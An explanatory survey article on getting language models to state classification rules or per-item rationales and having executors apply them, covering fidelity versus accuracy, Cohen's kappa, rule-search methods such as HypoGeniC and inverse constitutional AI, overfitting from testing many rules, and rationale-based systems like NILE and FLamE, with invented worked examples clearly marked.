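# Having language models explain their classifications and using the explanations to classify new items

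## The procedure, its parts and a worked example

A large language model is a program that developers train on a great deal of text until it can continue almost any text it receives. It can also classify things, such as by labeling a customer's message "complaint" or "not a complaint". A user can then ask it why it chose that label, or what rule its labels follow, and it replies in ordinary sentences. Someone else can use those sentences to label unlabeled messages.

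The procedure has four steps. A *labelling model* assigns a label to each item in a set. It then explains its labels in words. An *executor*, which can be a second model or a person, uses the explanation to label new items without seeing the labelling model's labels for them. Finally, a researcher compares the executor's labels either with the correct labels or with the labelling model's own labels for the same items. The new items have to be *held-out* items, meaning that they played no part in finding or writing the explanation. Otherwise, an explanation that only listed the old items with their labels would score perfectly but wouldn't help anyone label new ones.

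### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a *prompt* as an input that guides a generative model's output. For classification, the prompt usually comes from a template. The report's example is an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a slot for the tweet. A program fills the slot with each tweet in turn and sends the model a separate prompt for each. A model that serves as executor can use the same sort of template, with the explanation added above the slot.

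A short instruction may not make clear what the classes mean. One remedy is to put labelled examples in the prompt before the new item. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, calls this "few-shot" and typically uses 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. A prompt with an instruction and no examples is "zero-shot". The other remedy is *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue the model's training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Unlike putting examples in the prompt, this changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output.

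Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learning" is a misleading word for what happens with examples in a prompt, since the examples may only point the model to a task it already picked up in training. This makes the labels harder to explain, because part of the criterion may come from training and can't be found by reading the examples.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a set of tasks that test labelling and explaining separately. The models received strings of five lower-case words or numbers, each labelled True or False according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and had to label one more string. Another prompt showed the same examples and asked for the rule. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled with more than 90% accuracy on only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule; fine-tuning on 300 examples raised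 the number to 20. Sherburn and colleagues knew the right explanation in advance because they had generated the labels from it, an advantage nobody has with a model that labels real messages.

### Rationales and rules

A *rationale* explains one item's label, for example "this is a complaint because the customer's kettle leaks". A *rule* is a criterion that an executor can apply to any item of the same kind, for example "a message is a complaint if it reports a fault with a product".

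Suppose the next message is about a parcel that came a week late. Under the rule, it is immediately classed as not a complaint because no product is at fault, though that may not be a good answer. The rationale doesn't determine a label, so the executor would have to guess the criterion behind it. Several would fit, such as leaking kettles, faulty goods in general, or anything that displeases a customer. These criteria all give the kettle message the same label, but they give the parcel message different ones. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (2019) represents items as points in a space, where an explanation of one point's label covers a region around it. The explanation need not account for the label of a point outside that region, even when the classifier gives both points the same label. When an item has several explanations, the preferred one is the one that covers the most.

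A rationale is about a single input, whether the model writes it before or after choosing the label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes "predict-then-explain" systems, which write the rationale after choosing the label, from "explain-then-predict" systems, which write the rationale first and infer the label from it. In both cases, a new item would need its own rationale, which may give the label away, a problem called label leakage.

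Rationales can still be used to build a rule. Research on explaining classifiers calls an explanation of a single prediction "local" and an explanation of a model's overall behaviour "global". *CFIRE* (2025) builds a global set of rules from local explanations by generating candidate rules and then selecting among them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does something similar in plain language. Its labels record which of two texts an annotator preferred, and in its main experiments the labels come from people instead of a labelling model. A language model looks at each pair together with the preference and proposes principles that would explain it, in general terms such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups near-identical principles and keeps one from each group. It then has a model apply each remaining principle to the labelled pairs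 and counts how often the principle picks the right text, picks the wrong one or has no bearing. It drops principles that pick the wrong text more often than the right one, as well as those that bear on fewer than 10% of the pairs. The remaining principles form a short list for the executor to apply.

An explanation can also become code. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), a parser converts written explanations into small labelling functions, and a filter removes as many bad ones as it can without using any correct labels. The remaining functions label new examples, another component resolves conflicts between their labels, and an ordinary classifier is trained on the result.

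Unlike code, a rule written in English can give different results depending on which model, or executor, applies it. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing a set of human preferences, so that the executor had to choose the text people had liked less. They drew up the principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. A model without the principles agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time, while GPT-4o, using principles it had written, agreed 66% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, received the same principles and did no better than chance. A poor score may therefore be due to the executor, so any report of how well a rule works should also name the executor.

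### Good labels, or a description of the model

People run this procedure for two purposes, and a rule can serve one of them well and the other badly.

A company may want its messages sorted by a written criterion that staff can read, dispute and edit. The right measure for that purpose is *accuracy*, the share of items on which the executor's label matches the correct one. It doesn't matter whether the labelling model ever used the criterion.

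An auditor may instead want to know what the labelling model treats as a complaint. The auditor would then measure *fidelity*, the share of held-out items on which the executor's label matches the labelling model's, including items the labelling model got wrong. High fidelity doesn't establish that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what determines the model's output.

The best evidence that accuracy and fidelity can diverge comes from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained a student of the same design as its teacher to sort images. As they gave the student more material to imitate, it matched the teacher more often but became less accurate. This is possible because a student can be more accurate than its teacher only on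 items where the two disagree. *Faithful to What?* (2025) shows the opposite failure with simple linear formulas fitted to neural networks that predict numerical values. In several cases the formulas tracked the network's output closely but predicted the true values less well than the network, and sometimes less well than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. Both studies examine networks and formulas rather than written explanations, but the same definitions of accuracy and fidelity apply.

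Fidelity is also imperfect evidence about the model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most simplified stand-ins for a classifier only have to agree with it on a finite set of items. Sherburn and colleagues give an example in which a model that looks for "dog" in upper or lower case gives the same answers on lower-case strings as one that looks for it only in lower case, so it takes a string containing "DOG" to tell them apart. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open language models to interpret closed ones, finds that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attribution, that is, in how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

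### One hundred customer messages

In this invented example, a labelling model labels 30 of 100 held-out customer messages as complaints. The rule it gave earlier, when prompted, was "reports a fault with a product". An executor applies that rule to the same messages and labels 28 as complaints, including 22 of the labelling model's 30.

| | Executor: complaint | Executor: not a complaint | Total |
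|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelling model: complaint** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **Labelling model: not a complaint** | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| **Total** | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The two agree on 22 + 64 = 86 messages, so fidelity is 86%. That sounds high, but an executor that ignored the rule and always answered "not a complaint" would agree with the labelling model on 70. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, p_o, and the agreement p_e to be expected if both parties handed out their labels at random, each keeping to its own proportions:

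κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here both would answer "complaint" by chance on 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 of the messages and "not a complaint" on 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504, so p_e = 0.588. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.66. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the executor that always answers "not a complaint" gets 0.

It is harder to say whether 0.66 is good. A common scale counts anything from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs. In a real case, two people independently sorted 300 articles for the survey by Schulhoff and colleagues and agreed on 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Chance agreement there works out at about 58%, close to the 59% in the invented example, so the correction for chance does not explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.66. The executor agrees with the labelling model noticeably less than those two readers agreed with each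 other.

Suppose that, judged against the correct labels, the labelling model is right on 87 of the 100 messages and the executor on 89. They disagree on 14 messages, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of those. Both are therefore right on 81 messages and both wrong on 5, while only the labelling model is right on 6 and only the executor on 8. On these messages the rule is a slightly better classifier than the model that produced it, though a lead of two messages in a hundred could easily be luck. The rule is also an imperfect description of that model. It misses 8 of the 30 messages the model called complaints, perhaps because they were about late parcels and rude staff. It also counts as complaints 6 messages that the model did not, which might be thank-you notes from customers whose broken lamp the shop had replaced.

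Rewriting the rule to also cover the 8 missing messages would raise fidelity to 94%. But if the labelling model had been wrong on 5 of the 8, accuracy would drop from 89% to 87%, because the rule would now reproduce the model's mistakes. In that case, the change would be worth making for an auditor who wants to know how the model classifies messages, but not for a company that wants its post sorted correctly.

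Kappa does not remove the agreement that arises because two classifiers are both usually right. Two classifiers that are right on 87 and 89 messages out of 100 must agree on at least 76, and would agree on about 79 if their mistakes were independent. Stanton and colleagues make the same point with independent models: one that is 75% accurate must agree with one that is 95% accurate on at least 70% of items, though neither has learned from the other. As a control, they train another student on an unrelated teacher and check how well it matches the first teacher. For the customer messages, the control would be a rule stated by a different labelling model. If that rule also reached 86% agreement with the first model, the figure would reflect that both get most messages right, and we would learn little from it about the first model in particular.

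The right ceiling for agreement with a language model is also not always 100%, because many models draw their output at random from the probabilities they compute, so one message can get different labels on different runs. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which trains a small program to imitate the decisions of a language-model agent, therefore first measures how well the agent agrees with itself. Over 1,998 recorded decisions, each replayed 20 times, self-agreement was between 0.93 and 0.94 when the agent had one set of information and between 0.77 and 0.80 when it had another (on a scale that gives both classes equal weight). The imitator's score is its agreement with the recorded decisions divided by the agent's self-agreement. This ratio can exceed 1. For example, if a labelling model answers "complaint" to some message nine times in ten, two of its runs will agree with probability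 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while an executor that always answers "complaint" will agree with any one run with probability 0.9.

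## Inferring a written rule from labelled items and applying it to new ones

The rule "reports a fault with a product" came from a single prompt. If the rule had been worded differently, the executor would have labelled some of the hundred messages differently, and perhaps more of them correctly. A researcher can therefore learn the rule by trying many wordings on items with known labels and keeping the one that works best.

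### What the search maximises

Write xᵢ for a labelled item, yᵢ for its label and r for a rule. An executor that reads the item together with the rule gives each possible label a probability. The search looks for the rule r* under which the actual labels are most probable:

r* = argmaxᵣ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, r)

Adding the logarithms ranks rules in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. The executor's weights stay fixed, and only its prompt changes. The sum has no term that favors rules for seeming natural to people, but a researcher can add one.

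Suppose there are three labelled messages and two classes. The executor gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 under rule A, and 0.6 each under rule B. Multiplying the probabilities gives A a score of 0.324 and B a score of 0.216, so A scores higher even though the executor gets all three messages right with B and only two with A. Many methods count right answers instead, and would choose B. Counting is the only option when the executor returns a label without a probability.

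Inverse constitutional AI turns preferences into a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues define its goal as finding the list of at most n principles with which a model reproduces the largest share of the original preferences. The length limit makes it harder for the list to become a catalogue of individual cases. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a hypothesis must logically entail every observation. One mislabelled message would then exclude every sensible rule about complaints, whereas it only lowers their scores if rules are scored by how many labels they reproduce.

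### Searching among sentences

Training can improve a network's weights in small steps because it can calculate which direction reduces the error. This doesn't work for sentences, because words can't be increased or decreased slightly. The usual solution is to have one model propose whole sentences and another test them.

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) inferred written descriptions from examples and applied them to new items before large language models existed. They knew of no earlier work that framed learning in general as a search over sentences. They trained an executor to estimate how well a picture fits a description, and a proposer to write descriptions of example pictures, using 9,000 small tasks that came with descriptions. In a new task, the system received four pictures with something in common, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle,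 but no description. The proposer wrote ten candidate descriptions, the system kept the one that scored best on the four pictures, and the executor used it to judge whether a fifth picture belonged with them.

The system was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best system that learned without an intermediate description. When the researchers supplied the true description, accuracy rose to 78%. The executor therefore misclassified 22% of pictures even with the right rule, and having to infer the rule lowered accuracy by another 8 points. The inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones, though a description that only mentioned a circle could be enough to rule out a picture without one. All four examples belonged to the class, so a description that fits every picture would also fit them, and the score alone could not exclude it.

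A second experiment, on editing strings of letters, measured how much the search contributes. The system produced the right string 66% of the time with one proposed description per task, and 80% with the best of 100. With descriptions written by human annotators, it was right 75% of the time, a score lowered partly by annotators who had written things like "I have no idea".

*Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) challenged the idea that a classifier should base its decisions on a sentence. Its system learned from descriptions during training but classified new pictures directly, and it beat the system of Andreas and colleagues on two sets of tasks. Relying on a readable rule is risky because a sentence can leave out something the classifier needs, and the loss is worse when there are few descriptions to learn from.

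### From a single guess to a loop

A large language model can both propose and apply rules without special training. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) showed a model five inputs with their outputs, said that a friend had written the outputs by following an instruction, and asked what the instruction was. They used 24 tasks, from forming plurals to deciding whether a film review is positive, with 100 different sets of five examples for each task. They scored each instruction by giving it to a model without any examples and checking the answers on 100 held-out items.

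InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote instructions that scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for instructions by people who had seen the same examples. Instructions by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5. Some of InstructGPT's instructions were nearly right, such as "Add 's' to the end of each word" for plurals, but for antonyms it wrote "Reverse the input". The model had one attempt at each instruction and could not test or revise it.

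A loop lets the model revise its rule after seeing its mistakes. Suppose a proposer reads 20 labelled customer messages and suggests the rule "reports a fault with a product". An executor applies this rule to 100 other labelled messages and misses the ones about late parcels. The proposer sees those mistakes and suggests "reports a problem with a product or its delivery". The executor applies the new wording to the same 100 messages, and the new wording replaces the old if it scores higher. After some number of rounds, the researcher stops the loop, and the executor applies the best wording to unlabelled messages.

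In *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022), a language model repeatedly generates explanations of a dataset and ranks them by how well they work as prompts. The search used GPT-J, a relatively small model. On two of four classification datasets, the prompt it found also beat human-written prompts when GPT-3 did the classifying.

A search has to divide its effort between rules that have done well so far and rules it has barely tested. HypoGeniC, the system that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, does this with a formula from the study of gambling machines with unknown odds:

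reward = share of items labelled correctly + α √(log t / m)

Here m is the number of items on which the system has tested the rule, t is the number of training items processed so far, and α sets the size of the bonus for rules with few tests. With t = 100 and α = 0.5, a rule that was right on 60 of 80 items scores 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87, while one that was right on 7 of 10 scores 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04. The second rule takes priority for the next item, and its bonus shrinks as it is tested more.

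HypoGeniC applies the highest-ranked rules to each new training item. If enough of them misclassify it, the item goes into a pool of hard cases. When the pool holds ten items, the model writes new rules from them, and the system keeps the best 3 or 20 rules, depending on the setting. Zhou and colleagues used 200 training items and 300 test items per task. In an invented task about shoe sales, every model found the true rule, that customers buy shoes in the colour of their shirt. The real tasks were harder. With Claude 2.1, accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 75.3%, against 51.0% with three labelled examples in the prompt. For predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, the figures were 61.3% and 60.0%. That difference is well within the sampling error, which is about 5 points either way for 300 items.

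Developers have long since replaced the models behind these results. A newer prompt optimiser, *GEPA* (2025), has a language model reflect in words on its trials and derive high-level rules for the next prompt. Across six tasks, it beat a reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts a model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, until then the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. One of the benchmarks is a mathematics competition, where a good prompt gives advice on how to solve problems. The results are therefore good evidence that the loop can improve a prompt with relatively few trial runs, but weaker evidence that it finds good criteria for sorting items.

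### Applying several rules at once

One rule is often not enough. Zhou and colleagues found that most rules for hotel reviews described only the genuine reviews or only the fake ones. An executor with a list of rules has to decide which apply and what to do when they conflict.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on these decisions. They ran inverse constitutional AI on three sets of human preferences with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and applied each list of principles in several ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose between two texts. In another, a model applied each principle separately, and the text favoured by the most principles won. Given the same list, the two methods chose the same text only 73% of the time. On new pairs, the model that read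 the whole list matched the human preference in 64.5% of cases, while the majority vote matched it in 60.7%. A model that reads the whole list can fill gaps in it with its own preferences, so part of its lead may not come from the principles.

The procedure can also be written as a tree of yes-or-no questions, but some simple procedures need very large trees. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among d principles, for odd d, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree for a priority list, in which the first applicable principle decides, needs only 2d + 1, or 59. Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority lists, which may be why they did worst here, at 58.0%.

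Individual principles are also ambiguous. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured about 72% of the time. The same model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement would have occurred without changing the model. A refined procedure, ICAI+, tests candidate principles early, discards weak ones and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. It raised agreement between the model and the majority vote from 73% to 78%, but hardly changed agreement between models.

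These problems also matter to people who write their own rules. A *policy-based classifier* is a model that takes a written policy along with each item and returns the label the policy calls for, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. Clifford and colleagues tested general-purpose models, and a model built to apply written policies may be more consistent. But if the policy doesn't specify which of two clauses takes precedence, the classifier still has to resolve this somehow, and the operator can't tell how from the policy.

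### Rules that succeed by luck

A search that tries enough rules will find some that fit by accident. Take 20 items, half in each class, and a worthless rule with which the executor is right half the time by chance. The probability that it gets at least 15 of the 20 right is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. Among 200 such rules, about four will reach 75% or more. If their luck is independent, the best of them will reach at least 80% in roughly seven searches out of ten. A researcher who reports the winner's score on those 20 items would be reporting luck.

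Testing on more items helps a good deal. On 200 items, the best of 200 worthless rules would typically score only about 60%. A fresh held-out set is a surer protection. On 20 new items, each of the four lucky rules has only a 2% chance of reaching 75% again. However, the fresh set works only once. If the researcher tests ten shortlisted rules on it and reports the best score, the set has become part of the search, and an unbiased estimate requires another set.

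The main results for HypoGeniC have this weakness because they are the best figures across all settings, numbers of training items and ways of applying the rules. Zhou and colleagues also give results for a narrower choice, using all 200 training items and only the single most accurate rule. Claude 2.1 then scores 67.3% on hotel reviews instead of 75.3%, and 57.7% on headlines instead of 61.3%. The lower headline score is below the 60.0% it got from three examples. Some of the difference on the reviews is probably real, since one-sided rules work better in combination. Still, we can't tell from the higher figures how much of the gain would hold on new data.

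Inverse constitutional AI shows the effect more directly. Clifford and colleagues chose up to 30 principles from a pool of about 100, adding at each step the one that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. The majority vote then matched 69.5% of the training preferences but only 60.7% of the new ones, a drop of almost 9 points. A language model given the same lists dropped by only about 2 points, from 66.4% to 64.5%. The selection had favoured principles that happened to work in a majority vote on the training pairs, and this advantage didn't carry over to new pairs. With ICAI+ the majority vote dropped by less than 6 points. Its principles were better, but it also chose from a pool of only 50, which made it less likely to pick principles that fit the training pairs by chance.

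Another protection is to demand stronger evidence when there are more candidate rules. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) does this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests. For 200 rules, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025. A rule would then need to get 18 of the 20 items right, because chance alone produces 17 or more about once in 800 tries, which is too often to meet the threshold. By this standard, the paper's system, ExperiGen, found more valid rules than HypoGeniC at every dataset size.

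### Rules compared with examples

A simpler option is to skip the rule and show the executor the labelled examples. In 2022 this was clearly better. Honovich and colleagues found that models given five examples and no instruction reached 80% or more on most tasks, while InstructGPT's written instructions averaged 43.6 across the same tasks.

HypoGeniC's rules did better than labelled examples, but the comparison used only three examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, found that models sorting items into two classes keep improving until they have about 16 to 32 examples, and need more when there are more classes. On the hotel reviews, the most effective way of applying HypoGeniC's rules also gave the executor some training examples on which each rule had worked, so part of that result may be due to the examples.

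*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on seven real tasks, including detecting fake reviews, detecting signs of stress in Reddit posts and predicting the number of citations a paper will get. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on items from different sources than the training items.

| What the executor receives | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B |
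|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, no rules | 65.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Rules written without seeing examples | 62.4 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Rules proposed once from examples | 66.1 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 61.6 |
| Rules from HypoGeniC | 71.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Rules from HypoGeniC and research papers | 75.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 74.9 |

Asking once for rules is unreliable. It clearly beat the examples with Qwen, made almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini and did worse with the other two models, although the text of the paper claims an advantage for every method that learns rules from data. Testing and revising the rules beat the examples with three models and matched them with Llama. The highest scores came from rules that also drew on published research, so part of their advantage came from outside the labelled items.

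For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the training items. It scored 77.3% on items from new sources, about the same as the best rules. On items from the same sources as its training data, it scored 84.7%, 8.7 points higher than the best rules. Fine-tuning probably picked up patterns that are specific to a source and hard to put into a general sentence. A company whose messages all arrive through one web form may want those patterns, and a readable rule would then be less accurate.

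Accuracy can also fall when a different model applies the rules. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.3% with its own rules, but Llama scored 64.5% with the same ones. When Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek applied one another's rules, the average loss was 3.4 points. None of these models is newer than early 2025, and the newest that Clifford and colleagues tested were small versions of GPT-5.4. How well the strongest models of 2026 would propose or apply rules is an open question.

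A search can reach high accuracy without finding the true rule. *HypoBench* tests whether the search found it, using artificial datasets whose labels come from a known rule. Its score is the share of relevant features that the search found, multiplied by how correctly the inferred rules describe their effect. The best score was 93.8% on the easiest datasets, where a single feature decides the label, and 38.8% where the label depended on combinations of features up to four conditions deep.

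### Correct labels and a model's own labels

The source of the labels yᵢ doesn't change the objective, but it does change what the rule describes. If the labels are correct, the score estimates the rule's accuracy. HypoGeniC's rules, for example, describe fake reviews and popular tweets rather than a model's classifications of them. The rule describes the labelling model only when the labels are that model's own, in which case the score estimates the rule's fidelity to the model.

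Inverse constitutional AI is close to the second case. There is no correct preference apart from what the annotators chose, so the principles describe the annotators. If a model made the choices instead, the same algorithm would produce a description of the model. Another model could propose the rules from those labels, so the labelling model would not have to explain itself. The result would therefore not show whether a model can state its own rule.

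A model may make little use of the labels when it writes a rule, however. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) had GPT-4o write rules for five tasks, sometimes with 30 labelled examples and sometimes with only a description of the task. Single rules averaged 62.7% accuracy when written with examples and 62.1% without. The examples had little influence on the rules even when the researchers swapped the labels. One task was to find patterns in when a model hallucinates, or produces false content. The best rules for it reached between 62% and 67%, and examples did not consistently improve them.

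Examples helped more in *HypoBench*, where they improved the rules of three of the four models, by 11 points in Qwen's case. The studies differ in their tasks and in how the executor used the rules, so they don't directly contradict each other. *HypoBench* also includes an artificial college admissions task with reversed rules, so that students with an F in mathematics are admitted. Three of the four models could still recover the simplest of these rules, but the average score fell below 15% on more complex ones.

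A proposer that relies on prior knowledge does no harm if the aim is to label items correctly, since a good guess about fake reviews is still a good rule. In an audit, however, this can hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Suppose a model labels any message with an order number as a complaint. The proposer may write a conventional rule such as "expresses dissatisfaction", which would match most of the model's labels but miss the effect of order numbers. To check for this, the auditor can have the same proposer write a control rule from the name of the task alone. The inferred rule should match the model's labels on held-out messages better than the control does.

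## Explaining items one at a time and classifying from the rationale

A rule has to cover every message in a sentence or a short list, so it leaves out details that matter only for some of them. A separate rationale for each message can include those details, such as a customer's kettle or parcel, and the executor can use it to label the message. But someone has to write the rationale before anyone knows the right label.

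Much of the research on this approach uses the e-SNLI dataset. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) describes how it was built. Its roughly 570,000 sentence pairs come from an older dataset, whose builders took the first sentence from an image caption and had workers write the second. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For e-SNLI, other workers explained the correct labels in their own words. Researchers therefore have plenty of human rationales to train models on, but the workers already knew the correct labels when they wrote them.

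### Writing the rationale before the label

The obvious approach is to have one model write a rationale from the item alone and another infer the label from that rationale. Kumar and Talukdar argue that even if the second model sees only the rationale, the reasons stated in it may not affect the label. The first model must already have worked out the correct label in order to explain it. Human explanations also tend to follow a different template for each label, so the second model can infer the label from the template and ignore the rest.

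The arrangement was also less accurate than a model given the sentences directly. It labelled 86.2% of new e-SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 91.5% for the direct model, and 56.1% of sentence pairs from other sources, compared with 79.3%.

A large language model can do both steps in one reply by reasoning in writing before answering. This "chain-of-thought" prompting helps a great deal with arithmetic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, adapted it to classification by asking the model to list clues in the text, reason from them, and then choose a label. The method reached 97.39% on a standard set of film-review sentences, 1.24 points above the previous best. But the prompts also contained labelled examples that a fine-tuned model had picked from the full training set, so we can't tell from this result how much the reasoning contributed.

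One of their illustrations shows how a reason can be weaker than the label it supports. When asked whether "press the delete key" is positive or negative, a model replied "Neutral", which wasn't an option. When asked to think step by step, it responded that it couldn't decide. With the new prompt, it answered "Negative" because deleting something implies removal. The label is sensible for a line from a film review, but a human reader would more likely justify it by saying that the reviewer wants to be rid of the film.

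*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested seven prompting methods on five datasets, from news topics to sarcasm, with small and large models and no labelled examples in the prompt. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, or a majority vote over several such answers, typically improved large models by 1 to 3%. More elaborate methods, which explore a tree or network of partial arguments, often did no better than asking for the label directly and sometimes did worse, especially with small models. Performance rose with a moderate amount of reasoning but fell with more.

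Guo and colleagues suggest that classification mostly depends on understanding what a text means, which doesn't break down into steps the way a calculation does. Many of the methods, including the majority vote, also produced 10 to 100 times as much text. That is a lot of extra text to generate for perhaps one to three more correct labels per hundred when a company only wants its messages sorted.

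### Writing the label before the rationale

The model can instead choose the label first and explain it afterwards. The label is then as accurate as it would be without an explanation, but it can't depend on the rationale, which hasn't been written yet. Kumar and Talukdar point out that nothing in this order ensures that the rationale matches the reason for the choice.

Giving a model the correct label doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, gave GPT-3 the correct labels for 250 sentence pairs and 250 commonsense questions and asked it to explain them. Three raters judged each explanation, and all three accepted only 31.5% of those for sentence pairs and 46.3% of those for questions. With four more explanations per item, all three raters accepted at least one explanation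 for 51.2% of the sentence pairs and 79.5% of the questions. The researchers then trained a filter on the raters' judgments to pick out acceptable explanations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations for the correct label even on items it had labelled wrongly, so it could argue well for a label it would not have chosen. A convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence of how a model arrived at its label.

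### Writing one rationale for each possible label

A third arrangement doesn't require knowing the label in advance. One model writes a rationale for every candidate label, and a second model chooses among them. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) gives the example of a caption about men playing frisbee in the woods and the question of whether a group is playing. The rationale for "true" is that the men are playing a game of frisbee, the one for "false" is that frisbee is not a type of game, and the one for "maybe" is that the men might be playing a game. The second model should easily choose "true" if it knows what frisbee is.

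Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, has three generators, each trained on human explanations of one label. For a new pair of sentences, each generator writes a rationale for its own label. In the simplest version, the executor reads the sentences with one rationale at a time and scores how well they fit, and NILE picks the label whose rationale scores highest. This version was right on 90.7% of new e-SNLI pairs, less than a percentage point below the model that read the sentences directly. On pairs from other sources, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 79.3% for the direct model.

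However, the executor can infer from the wording which label a rationale supports, label the sentences by itself, and give the highest score to the rationale for that label without checking whether it fits the sentences. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the right rationale competes with rationales for the same label taken from other items. The executor can't choose between these by label, so it has to check which one fits the sentences.

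They tested whether this worked by comparing versions with and without the extra training. Deleting all the rationales reduced both to 33.8% accuracy, about chance for three labels. This was a weak test, because without rationales the executor's three inputs are identical and it can only guess. A better test was to replace each rationale with a random one written for the same label but a different item. Without the extra training, accuracy only fell from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content of the rationales hardly mattered. With it, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%.

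The extra training had taught the executor to reject this kind of mismatch, so a large drop was to be expected. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the system may have learned other shortcuts. The test also doesn't show why the executor selects one rationale over another, because the executor is a neural network that outputs no reasons. But it does show that the decisions depend on the rationales' claims about the item, which is hard to show with either of the simpler arrangements.

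### Useful rationales with bad logic

FLamE uses the same arrangement when labelled examples are scarce. GPT-3, fine-tuned on 16 explained examples per class, writes a rationale for each label. A much smaller model then reads the item with each rationale in turn and scores all the labels each time. The label with the highest score across all the rationales becomes the answer. A rationale for "false" can therefore lead to the answer "true", for example because it is a poor argument for "false". The table gives percentage accuracy on e-SNLI with two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage (about 1.3 billion parameters) and Davinci (about 175 billion).

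| Method | Babbage | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 gives only a label | 56.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3 explains, then labels | 33.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3 labels, then explains | 60.3 | 70.1 |
| FLamE with a single rationale, written without a label | 68.4 | 73.3 |
| FLamE with a rationale for each label | 77.9 | 84.3 |

FLamE's headline gains are 17.6 percentage points over GPT-3 Babbage and 5.7 over GPT-3 Davinci, but the two baselines differ. The Babbage baseline gives a label and then explains it, while the Davinci baseline gives only a label. A stricter baseline is the same kind of small classifier trained without any rationales, which scored 78.3%. Compared with that, Babbage's rationales added nothing and Davinci's added 6 points.

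Explaining first lowered Davinci's score here by 28 points. Zhou, Zhang and Tan suggest that explanations in arithmetic work like instructions for reaching the answer, but explanations of how two sentences relate do not. The loss may not occur with current models, because Davinci was fine-tuned on very few examples and the large models in the 2026 comparison generally gained a little from reasoning first.

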